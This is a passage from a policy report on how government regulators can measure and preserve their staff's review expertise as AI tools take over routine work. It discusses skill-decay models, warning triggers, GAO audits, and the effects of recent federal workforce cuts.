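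A decay rate borrowed from published research is a poor substitute for testing, because it may not apply to regulators. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses borrowed rates to model how institutions lose the ability to contest decisions made by AI. In the model, capacity falls by 8 percent a year when institutions delegate fully to AI, and by a further 9 percent when that capacity goes unused. The rates come from work on outsourcing, privatisation, organisational memory and individual skill, none of which measured regulators reviewing technical files.

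Some of the evidence also conflicts with the rates. Sahoo supports the 9 percent yearly loss partly with studies said to show that people lose 10 to 20 percent of a cognitive skill per month, which compounds to between 72 and 93 percent a year. One of the works cited for those monthly losses is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". That title does not suggest rapid fading, and verbal short-term memory is different from the memory that a reviewer's judgment relies on.

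The size of the reserve depends heavily on the loss rate. If training takes four years, the reserve must be 1.3 times the requirement at a 9 percent yearly loss and about 44 times at a 10 percent monthly loss. Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain and tries others, which give between 8 and 50 years until institutions can no longer recover. With results that far apart, the model can illustrate a mechanism, but an agency can't use it to decide when to start training.

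### When the work outgrows the skill

So far the requirement has stayed fixed, but it can also rise. Chan and colleagues, writing about AI companies' oversight of their own research, define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight people achieve. AI can widen this gap by producing more work to review, making more errors or raising the stakes of each decision. It can narrow it by making fewer errors than people do or helping them check the work.

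Suppose the reactor unit gets 200 files a year and 20 contain a serious error. If the unit catches 80 percent of the errors, it misses four. If the number of files doubles and the share with errors stays the same, there are 40 errors, and the unit has to catch 90 percent to still miss only four. That takes about 48 percent more skill on the scale used above, even if the unit has time to review every file. A unit whose test scores stayed the same would fall well short of the skill it needed.

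*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the extreme form of this problem "oversight saturation", in which AI agents act faster than people can review them. It warns that this can happen long before any particular failure gets through. An agency therefore needs to track workload as well as skill, separately for each role. At the ICLR conference, submissions rose by 60 percent between 2024 and 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled after the organisers introduced a reciprocal reviewing requirement. But this did not cover area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions. Gan and Gan calculate that submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1, although a count of everyone involved would have shown plenty of new capacity.

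### One index or several indicators

Combining all of an agency's measures into one index gives poor warning, because averaging can hide a sharp fall in one of them. If an index averages five indicators that all stand at 100, and the intake of new reviewers drops to 40, the index falls only to 88. A manager who noticed that fall would not know from the index whether to hire, retrain or redistribute the work. A single number is still easy to publish and for a legislature to follow, and an index like Bednar's can compare hundreds of agencies.

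Chan and colleagues favour reading several metrics together, but they acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators and that the chance to intervene may have narrowed considerably by the time the numbers look bad. A panel of metrics is more useful if it includes signals that should change early and sets a specific response to each one. The table shows a possible panel for the reactor unit, listing the signals in the order they should change when AI takes over routine work.

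| Indicator | Trigger | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work log | A reviewer does no independent calculation for three months | Assign that reviewer the next suitable calculation | Unit head |
| Junior intake | Fewer trainees than the departures expected within the training lag | Open a training post | Head of division |
| Senior exits | Only one person is left who can catch a listed error | Pair that person with a colleague on every relevant file | Unit head |
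| Unaided test | Staff catch fewer than 69% of errors | Retest, then start refresher training if the result holds | Training manager |
| Unaided test | Staff catch fewer than 60% of errors | Require a second independent check before approval | Head of division |
| Missed errors | A serious error comes to light after approval | Recheck earlier approvals that relied on the same judgment | Chief reviewer |

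The work log changes first because staff stop doing calculations as soon as the tool does them, before they have had time to forget how. Junior intake falls next, when managers conclude they need fewer beginners. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that AI output can make it look as if a firm has replaced its skilled staff when it still depends on them. The firm then cuts junior hiring, and the shortage of experienced people appears only years later. The argument rests mostly on evidence from software companies, and no study has followed an oversight agency through the whole sequence. The order can also change. In 2025, many US agencies lost senior staff to deferred resignation before AI could have had much effect on their skills.

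The panel leaves out staff's own opinions of how well they work with AI. Rohde cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with the AI tools of the time but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved since, but people may be no better at judging their own performance.

For missed errors, the agency should also record when each one was found. Chan and colleagues suggest noting whether a defect was found during review, after review or once the work was in use, and how serious it was. If reviewers find as many errors as before but find more of them after approval, the unit has a problem that can't be seen from the total.

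### False warnings and late ones

Every trigger will sometimes go off without good reason. The next table shows how often this would happen on the reactor unit's unaided test, with 100 faulty cases per round. It compares a unit that has kept its original d′ of 2.12 with one that has fallen to the warning level of 1.77.

| Warn when measured d′ is below | Clean cases | Chance of a warning if skill is unchanged | Chance of a warning if skill has fallen to 1.77 |
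|---|---|---|---|
| 1.77 | 100 | 6% | 50% |
| 2.00 | 100 | 29% | 86% |
| 2.00 | 400 | 23% | 93% |

A trigger set exactly at the warning level misses half of the units that have reached it. Raising the trigger to 2.00 catches most of them but produces a false warning in more than a quarter of rounds. Acting only when a retest with new cases is also below 2.00 cuts false warnings to about 8 percent, but it also reduces the share of real declines caught from 86 percent to 73 percent.

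How sensitive a trigger should be depends on the harm done by false and late warnings. Unnecessary refresher training wastes some weeks but still gives reviewers practice. A late warning can leave the agency short of skill for as long as training takes. That favours a sensitive trigger for responses that cause little disruption, and a stricter one for more disruptive responses, such as holding up approvals. Starting with a less disruptive response matters even more when there are several indicators. If five indicators each had a 10 percent chance of a false warning in a year, independently of each other, at least one would give a false warning in 41 percent of years, and managers who had to reorganise the unit each time would soon ignore the warnings.

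Managers can also game a trigger. Rohde raises this concern about proposed rules that would make firms report large AI-related job cuts, and it also applies to a regulator's panel. A manager could satisfy the intake trigger by hiring trainees who never work on a difficult file, or avoid a warning by lowering the minimum. A lower staffing target reduced the vacancy rate at the Energy Department's cleanup office in much the same way. An agency should set its triggers before it sees the results, and if it later changes them, it should report results under both the old and new triggers.

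### When a small reserve is enough

A second, independent check can greatly reduce the reserve an agency needs. In Gan and Gan's formula, the check's contribution is subtracted from the requirement. The reactor unit needs a skill of 2.11 above the baseline to catch 60 percent of errors. A separate program with the same false-alarm rate would halve that requirement if it caught 40 percent of errors by itself, and would reduce it to zero if it caught 60 percent.

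This works only if the second check is independent. A reviewer and a program that rely on the same faulty reference data will make the same mistake, and so may two AI tools. The agency can test this by planting errors that the main tool is known to miss and seeing whether the second check catches them.

Short outages also need less reserve. With q = 0.9, an outage of one period needs no margin above the requirement and an outage of two periods needs 11 percent, however long training takes. Average availability is a poor guide to the reserve needed, because a tool that is down a fifth of the time may fail briefly every week or stay down for a year. Accepting more false alarms during an outage also helps. In the simulation, the organisation with the strongest tool would catch 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5 percent if it let false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent.

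A licensing body that can safely postpone every decision until the tool is back needs no reserve for outages, but it will build up a backlog. After a six-month outage, the reactor unit would have about 100 files waiting, and its reviewers would have to clear them while new applications kept arriving. An inspectorate that oversees operating plants can't postpone its work in the same way, because the plants remain hazardous while it waits. Where the law sets a deadline, the agency needs the legal power to extend it before letting the reserve run down.

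## Auditing an agency's expertise from outside

An agency that tests its own reviewers and sets its own warning levels can choose easy test cases or change the levels, so someone outside the agency should check its figures. In the United States, this job falls mainly to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has warned about the government's management of its workforce since 2001.

### The High-Risk List

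GAO started the High-Risk List in 1990 with 14 areas of government that it considered especially vulnerable to fraud, waste or mismanagement, or in need of major reform. It updates the list about every two years, when a new Congress begins. It added "strategic human capital management" in 2001, narrowed that area to skills gaps in 2011, raised the area's rating in 2023 and left it unchanged in 2025.

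To leave the list, an area has to satisfy five criteria, and GAO rates each one as met, partially met or not met. GAO's *High-Risk Series*, the 2025 update, gave human capital these ratings:

| Criterion | Question | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Do top officials back a solution? | Met | OPM issued guidance on classifying AI jobs and set up shared hiring across agencies |
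| Capacity | Are there people and resources to carry it out? | Partially met | OPM offered internships and online courses but still had skills gaps of its own |
| Action plan | Does a plan address the causes? | Partially met | OPM had no plan for closing its own gaps |
| Monitoring | Does anyone track progress? | Partially met | OPM had identified the risks its gaps created |
| Demonstrated progress | Is the problem shrinking? | Not met | OPM helped agencies fill 75 percent of a set of urgent posts but missed another hiring goal |

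Skills gaps and staff shortages also help to keep other areas on GAO's high-risk list. In 2023 they contributed to the problems in 22 of 37 areas, according to Federal News Network's *Over half of GAO’s high-risk areas stem from critical skills gaps* (2023). In 2025 GAO counted 20 of the 37 areas other than human capital itself. The drop of two means little, because the count depends on how GAO classifies the causes of each area's problems.

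GAO gives an example for each of the 20 areas and labels it by type. Five of the labels include the word "skills", and the other 15 mention only staffing, training or workforce planning. For the FDA's oversight of medical products, the example is the number of vacant investigator posts, which doesn't measure how well the remaining investigators find problems.

### A rating of management

The five ratings describe how well the government manages its skills gaps, not how skilled its staff are. None of the evidence in the table comes from testing staff. OPM could meet all five criteria while reviewers at the NRC or the FDA became worse at finding errors. Much of the evidence is about whether agencies have followed GAO's recommendations, so a rating can rise without any change in staff's skills.

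The ratings also lag behind events. Those published in February 2025 cover actions up to early January, before the new administration took office, so they reflect none of the departures that followed. GAO will first account for those departures in its 2027 update. An office that can train a reviewer in one year could lose its experts and replace them between two updates.

Human capital has been on the list at all 13 updates from 2001 to 2025, so its presence there doesn't show whether the problem was worse in 2025 than in 2005. The individual ratings can change, but each has only three levels, and "partially met" covers everything from a first step to nearly finished work.

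GAO can measure skill directly. In 2024 it reported on 27 covert tests in which its investigators tried to carry prohibited items, such as pepper spray, into federal buildings. Contract guards missed the items in about half the tests. Each item served as a seeded error, and the guards' ability to detect such items is one of the five examples GAO labels as skills in the 2025 update. Nobody has run a comparable test on federal staff who review safety analyses.

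### The case for the list

Defenders of the list can fairly reply that it exists to get problems fixed, and that a chronic problem deserves a permanent place on it. In *High-Risk Series*, testimony to a House committee, Dodaro (2025), then head of GAO, put the financial benefits across all areas at nearly $759 billion over 19 years. He said that progress usually required action by Congress, commitment from agency leaders and involvement by the White House budget office. Holding a hearing on the day of publication helps to get action from Congress.

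GAO's High-Risk List can lead to metrics for an agency, as it did for the federal prison system, which GAO added in 2023. Dodaro told Congress that GAO would agree on specific metrics with the Bureau of Prisons, and by March 2024 the bureau's director had accepted 22, covering staffing, planning and monitoring. The bureau had a net gain of about 900 employees in 2024, but it still estimated that it was short more than 9,500 correctional officers.

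The results for human capital are less impressive. GAO credits work in that area with about $920 million in financial benefits since 2001, but more than $915 million of that came from the Army replacing military personnel with cheaper civilians. The saving may have been sensible, but it is hardly evidence of better expertise. GAO also counts more than 200 other benefits, many of them plans and analyses.

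An agency can also accept recommendations and then leave them unfulfilled for years. In July 2024, GAO made ten recommendations about the workforce of the Energy Department's cleanup office. The office agreed with all ten, but GAO reports that they were all still open in March 2026.

### What agencies did not analyse before cutting staff

GAO's studies of single agencies are more timely than the list. Several published in 2026 examined the recent workforce cuts and found that agencies had often not worked out what they would lose.

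The law bars the Defense Department from reducing its planned civilian workforce without analysing the effects on seven things, including workload, readiness and lethality. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) examined 14 parts of the department that had planned the largest cuts for fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Eleven had done some analysis, but it did not consistently meet the legal requirements, and officials said the department had not told them when or how to do it. Officials said the cuts made since January 2025 had brought benefits, such as better organisation, but had also strained capacity. The department had no plan to study the lessons from these cuts, but it accepted GAO's recommendation to make one.

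The seven things do not include staff expertise, so the department could comply fully without asking whether its remaining auditors can still judge a contractor's costs. Officials also said that the requirement covered deferred resignations but not the hiring freeze or the dismissal of probationary employees. According to Inside Government Contracts, the department hired 59,456 fewer civilians in 2025 than in an average year, which is more than the 46,229 who left through deferred resignation. The Defense Contract Audit Agency did win exemptions from the freeze for contract auditors, so someone had considered which posts the agency could not leave empty.

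The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) delivers aid and is not mainly an oversight body, but it shows what happens when an agency has no stated requirement. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) counted more than 4,300 departures in fiscal year 2025, or 17 percent of an average staff of about 25,134. Some of those who left may have been hard to replace. Government Executive's *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* (2026) reports that the probationary employees FEMA dismissed included some who had recently been promoted.

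FEMA made the cuts "without assessing whether it had the necessary staffing capacity to meet its mission", according to GAO (quoted in Inside Climate News, *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says*). It had scrapped its strategic plan in May 2025 and, according to NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says*, put off writing a new one until an advisory council had reported, which took another year. The council recommended that states take over much of the responsibility for disasters. A smaller FEMA might be adequate for a smaller role, but FEMA had not calculated how many people that role would need, or with which skills.

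The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is closer to an oversight agency, because its federal staff supervise the contractors who maintain US nuclear weapons. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reports that its workforce fell by 236 people, or 11.9 percent, from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025. The losses included nuclear engineers and contract specialists. The agency oversees about 70,000 contractor staff. If that number stayed the same, the ratio of contractor staff to federal employees rose from 35 to 40. In 2024 the agency began planning how many staff its growing workload would require, but it halted that work in 2025. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that the agency has also reduced its oversight of nuclear material security.

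### The Pentagon's weapons testing office

The clearest evidence of lost expertise in these audits concerns the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered its 126 authorised civilian posts cut to 30. Posts had recovered to 45 by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapons programmes to 173, but posts fell by a larger proportion, so the number of programmes per post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8.

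That ratio understates the problem, because programmes differ in the knowledge they require. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the officers who assess individual programmes said they had received more programmes, programmes in fields where they lacked expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as a particular gap. Assigning officers programmes outside their expertise is like giving B's files to E in the hypothetical reactor unit.

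The evidence is testimony from people whose office had just lost most of its posts, so they had reason to emphasise the harm. GAO did not test their skill, and Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Still, the claim is specific enough to check. The office could list the staff assigned to each programme and show who had previously assessed an electronic warfare system.

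The order was intended to save a projected $300 million a year, and the secretary later said he meant to accept more risk in acquiring weapons to reduce risk in operations. Some programmes also left the oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But nobody had estimated how many faults the smaller office would miss, which someone needs to know when deciding how much risk to accept.

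### When an agency refuses to answer

GAO learned about the testing office by interviewing its staff, but it had no such access to OPM. GAO (2026) asked OPM for documents on OPM's changes since 2025, its reasons for closing offices and its workforce planning. OPM commented on a draft but provided none of the documents, declined to meet and did not answer written questions. GAO therefore couldn't give a full account of what OPM had changed, why, at what cost, or with what effect on its work.

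GAO's count of the employees who left OPM showed that an outside auditor can measure an agency's separation rate or experience stock without its help if the personnel data are public. Measuring the in-house share or unaided skill requires the agency's cooperation. Even GAO's count depended on OPM, because OPM publishes the personnel files.

Federal law gives GAO a right to agencies' records and allows it to sue for them, but it has rarely sued, and a court dismissed its best-known suit in 2002. The political climate has also become less favourable. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that in March the White House budget director, Russ Vought, told agencies that GAO's views were "not binding" and argued that excessive deference to them had failed to protect taxpayers' money. FedScoop's *GAO cyber chief eyes workforce investments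 as watchdog does more with less* describes agencies stonewalling several GAO investigations.

An agency's refusal to share data doesn't prove that its expertise has either declined or held up. Its inspector general, who works inside the agency but also reports to Congress, can sometimes provide the missing information. OPM's inspector general named the staff reductions a top management challenge for 2026 and said they had created immediate gaps in operational capacity. A legislature could also require agencies to publish their test results and in-house shares every year, so outsiders wouldn't have to request them.

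### The missing staff survey

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) also cancelled the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey for fiscal year 2025, when many of the most experienced people were leaving. The survey asks government staff about their work, including whether their unit has the knowledge and skills it needs. Agencies lost one of the six factors in OPM's model for ranking skills gaps as well, because the model takes its measure of staff engagement from this survey.

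The survey relies on self-assessment, as the IAEA's competence ratings do, so it was never a test of expertise. But its results were comparable from year to year and across agencies, and nobody can now collect the missing year's data.

GAO had recommended that the NNSA track what its offices did in response to the survey's results. The NNSA finished building a tool for this in October 2025, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although the survey's cancellation meant there were no new results to track. The closure therefore shows only that the tool exists. The NNSA says it will use the tool when surveys resume.

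### GAO's own losses

GAO, itself an oversight agency, has also lost staff. In March 2026, its acting head told a House subcommittee about the departure of almost 200 employees, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. More than 120 had accepted early retirement or a payment to leave, and about 45 others had applied in a second round. The losses included analysts who carry out audits and were especially heavy in the information technology group.

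GAO's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would pay for the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. FedScoop puts the cut at roughly 450 posts, but a 10.2 percent cut would be about 365. GAO's acting head said the agency might take longer to start new work. Congress would notice such delays, but not a drop in the remaining auditors' skill.

FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* reports that GAO, in its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, intends to make it easier to hire specialists in data science, AI and cybersecurity. US government auditing standards require GAO and other audit organisations to have an external peer review at least every three years, in which auditors from elsewhere examine a sample of finished audits. Regulators could copy this by having engineers from another country's regulator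 re-examine a sample of closed files.

### Self-ratings compared with outside ratings

A study of computer projects gives some idea of how far an agency's view of itself can differ from an outsider's. Chief information officers rate the risk of their agencies' major IT investments, and GAO made its own ratings of 53 of them from the agencies' risk documents. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Better IT Dashboard Investment Risk Ratings* gives the results:

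| Comparison | Investments |
|---|---|
| GAO saw more risk than the agency | 24 |
| Same rating | 27 |
| GAO saw less risk than the agency | 2 |

In 24 of the 26 disagreements, the agency's rating was more favourable than GAO's. Random disagreements would split roughly evenly, so this suggests that agencies rate themselves too favourably, that GAO is stricter, or both. Out-of-date scores explain part of the difference, since agencies had not updated 21 of the 53 ratings on time. The departments of Commerce and Defense rejected GAO's recommendations and defended their own methods.

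The numbers come from IT projects and don't transfer to reviewers, but the method would suit the competence ratings that nuclear regulators give themselves under the IAEA's framework. An outsider could rate the same people from their work logs and closed files, then check whether the self-ratings tend to be higher or lower.

### Checks in other countries

Outside the United States, several bodies look at the staff of regulators, though with different methods.

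| Check | What it examines | How often | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits | Rules, training and records for states' aviation safety staff | Varies by state | Yes, as percentage scores |
| Reports under Article 70 of the EU AI Act | Money and staff of national AI authorities | Every two years | The Act does not require it |
| UK National Audit Office studies | Whatever the office selects | No fixed schedule | Yes |

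ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, sorts its audit questions into eight "critical elements" of safety oversight, one of which is qualified technical personnel. Auditors ask, for example, whether a state has set minimum qualifications for its inspectors, trains them and keeps records of the training. The score is the share of questions with a satisfactory answer. Unlike most measures of expertise, it can be compared across countries. However, it shows that a training system exists, not that an inspector can recognise a badly maintained aircraft.

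The FAA makes its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, and a bad result has immediate consequences. In January 2014 it downgraded India, which stopped Indian airlines from adding US services. India had just approved hiring 75 more full-time inspectors, and the FAA restored its rating in April 2015. GAO has no comparable sanction and relies on persuasion and Congress. A penalty speeds up hiring, but it also gives a regulator more reason to improve the figures assessors look at.

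Article 70 of the EU AI Act is unusually direct in requiring national authorities to have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and other subjects. By August 2025, member states had to send the European Commission their first report on the authorities' resources and whether they were adequate. The Commission passes the reports to a board of member states' representatives for discussion. The governments that fund the authorities therefore judge whether the funding is enough, and the article gives the public no right to see their reasoning.

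The UK's National Audit Office can examine a problem in more depth because it chooses its subjects. In 2022 it studied regulators of food, chemicals and competition that had taken on work from the EU after Brexit, and found they had trouble recruiting specialists such as vets, toxicologists and economists. A study like this can explain a shortage well, but it can't show whether the shortage has eased unless it is repeated.

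The IAEA comes closer to judging technical competence. At a government's invitation, it sends teams of experienced regulators from other countries to review the national nuclear regulator. The visitors know what a good safety review contains, but they see only what they have time to read during a one- or two-week visit, and the host knows when they are coming.

### How an agency can look more capable than it is

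Any of these checks can give too favourable a result, sometimes unintentionally. In early 2024, NASA reported that 29 percent of its major projects were within their original cost baselines, and later that year it reported 63 percent. According to GAO, NASA explained that it had cancelled some over-budget projects and added several new ones, and that the performance of the rest had not changed. An agency's average test score would rise in the same way if it stopped reviewing its most difficult type of application.

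| Indicator | How it can mislead | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of engineers | The agency retitles project managers as engineers | Publish all reclassifications and recalculate past years |
| Training hours | Staff click through online courses | Test the same people before and after |
| Unaided test score | Reviewers have seen the cases, or the weakest reviewers are away that day | Let outsiders keep the cases and choose who takes the test |
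| Recommendations closed | The agency builds a process that nobody uses | Ask for the results of the process a year later |

If the reactor unit retitled two project managers as nuclear engineers and gave each of its members 20 hours of online courses, its records would show nine nuclear engineers instead of seven, and 200 hours of training. B would still be the only person able to judge a test rig. An auditor could find this out in an afternoon by asking who can catch each kind of error and for a recent file in which each person did so.

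Leaked test cases are harder to spot. In its second unaided test, the unit caught 65 percent of errors, below its warning level of 69 percent. If its reviewers had seen 12 of the 100 faulty cases in advance and caught all of those, they would have caught 12 + 0.65 × 88 = 69.2 percent overall, enough to prevent the warning.

An auditor could look for leaks by mixing old and new cases, giving each old case only to reviewers who had not officially seen it. Suppose half of the 100 faulty cases are old. If all 50 had leaked, reviewers might catch 95 percent of the old cases and 65 percent of the new ones, a gap of about four standard errors. But if only 12 had leaked, they would catch about 73 percent of the old ones, an eight-point gap that could easily be due to chance. Preventing leaks by using new cases every time is therefore safer, even though new cases cost more to prepare.

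GAO could help run such tests without employing nuclear engineers. Specialists from other regulators could write the cases and agree on the answers. GAO would keep the cases and answers secret, assign the cases to reviewers, and publish the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of people tested. The specialists would have to come from regulators that rarely exchange staff with the agency, because someone with friends there might reveal a case.
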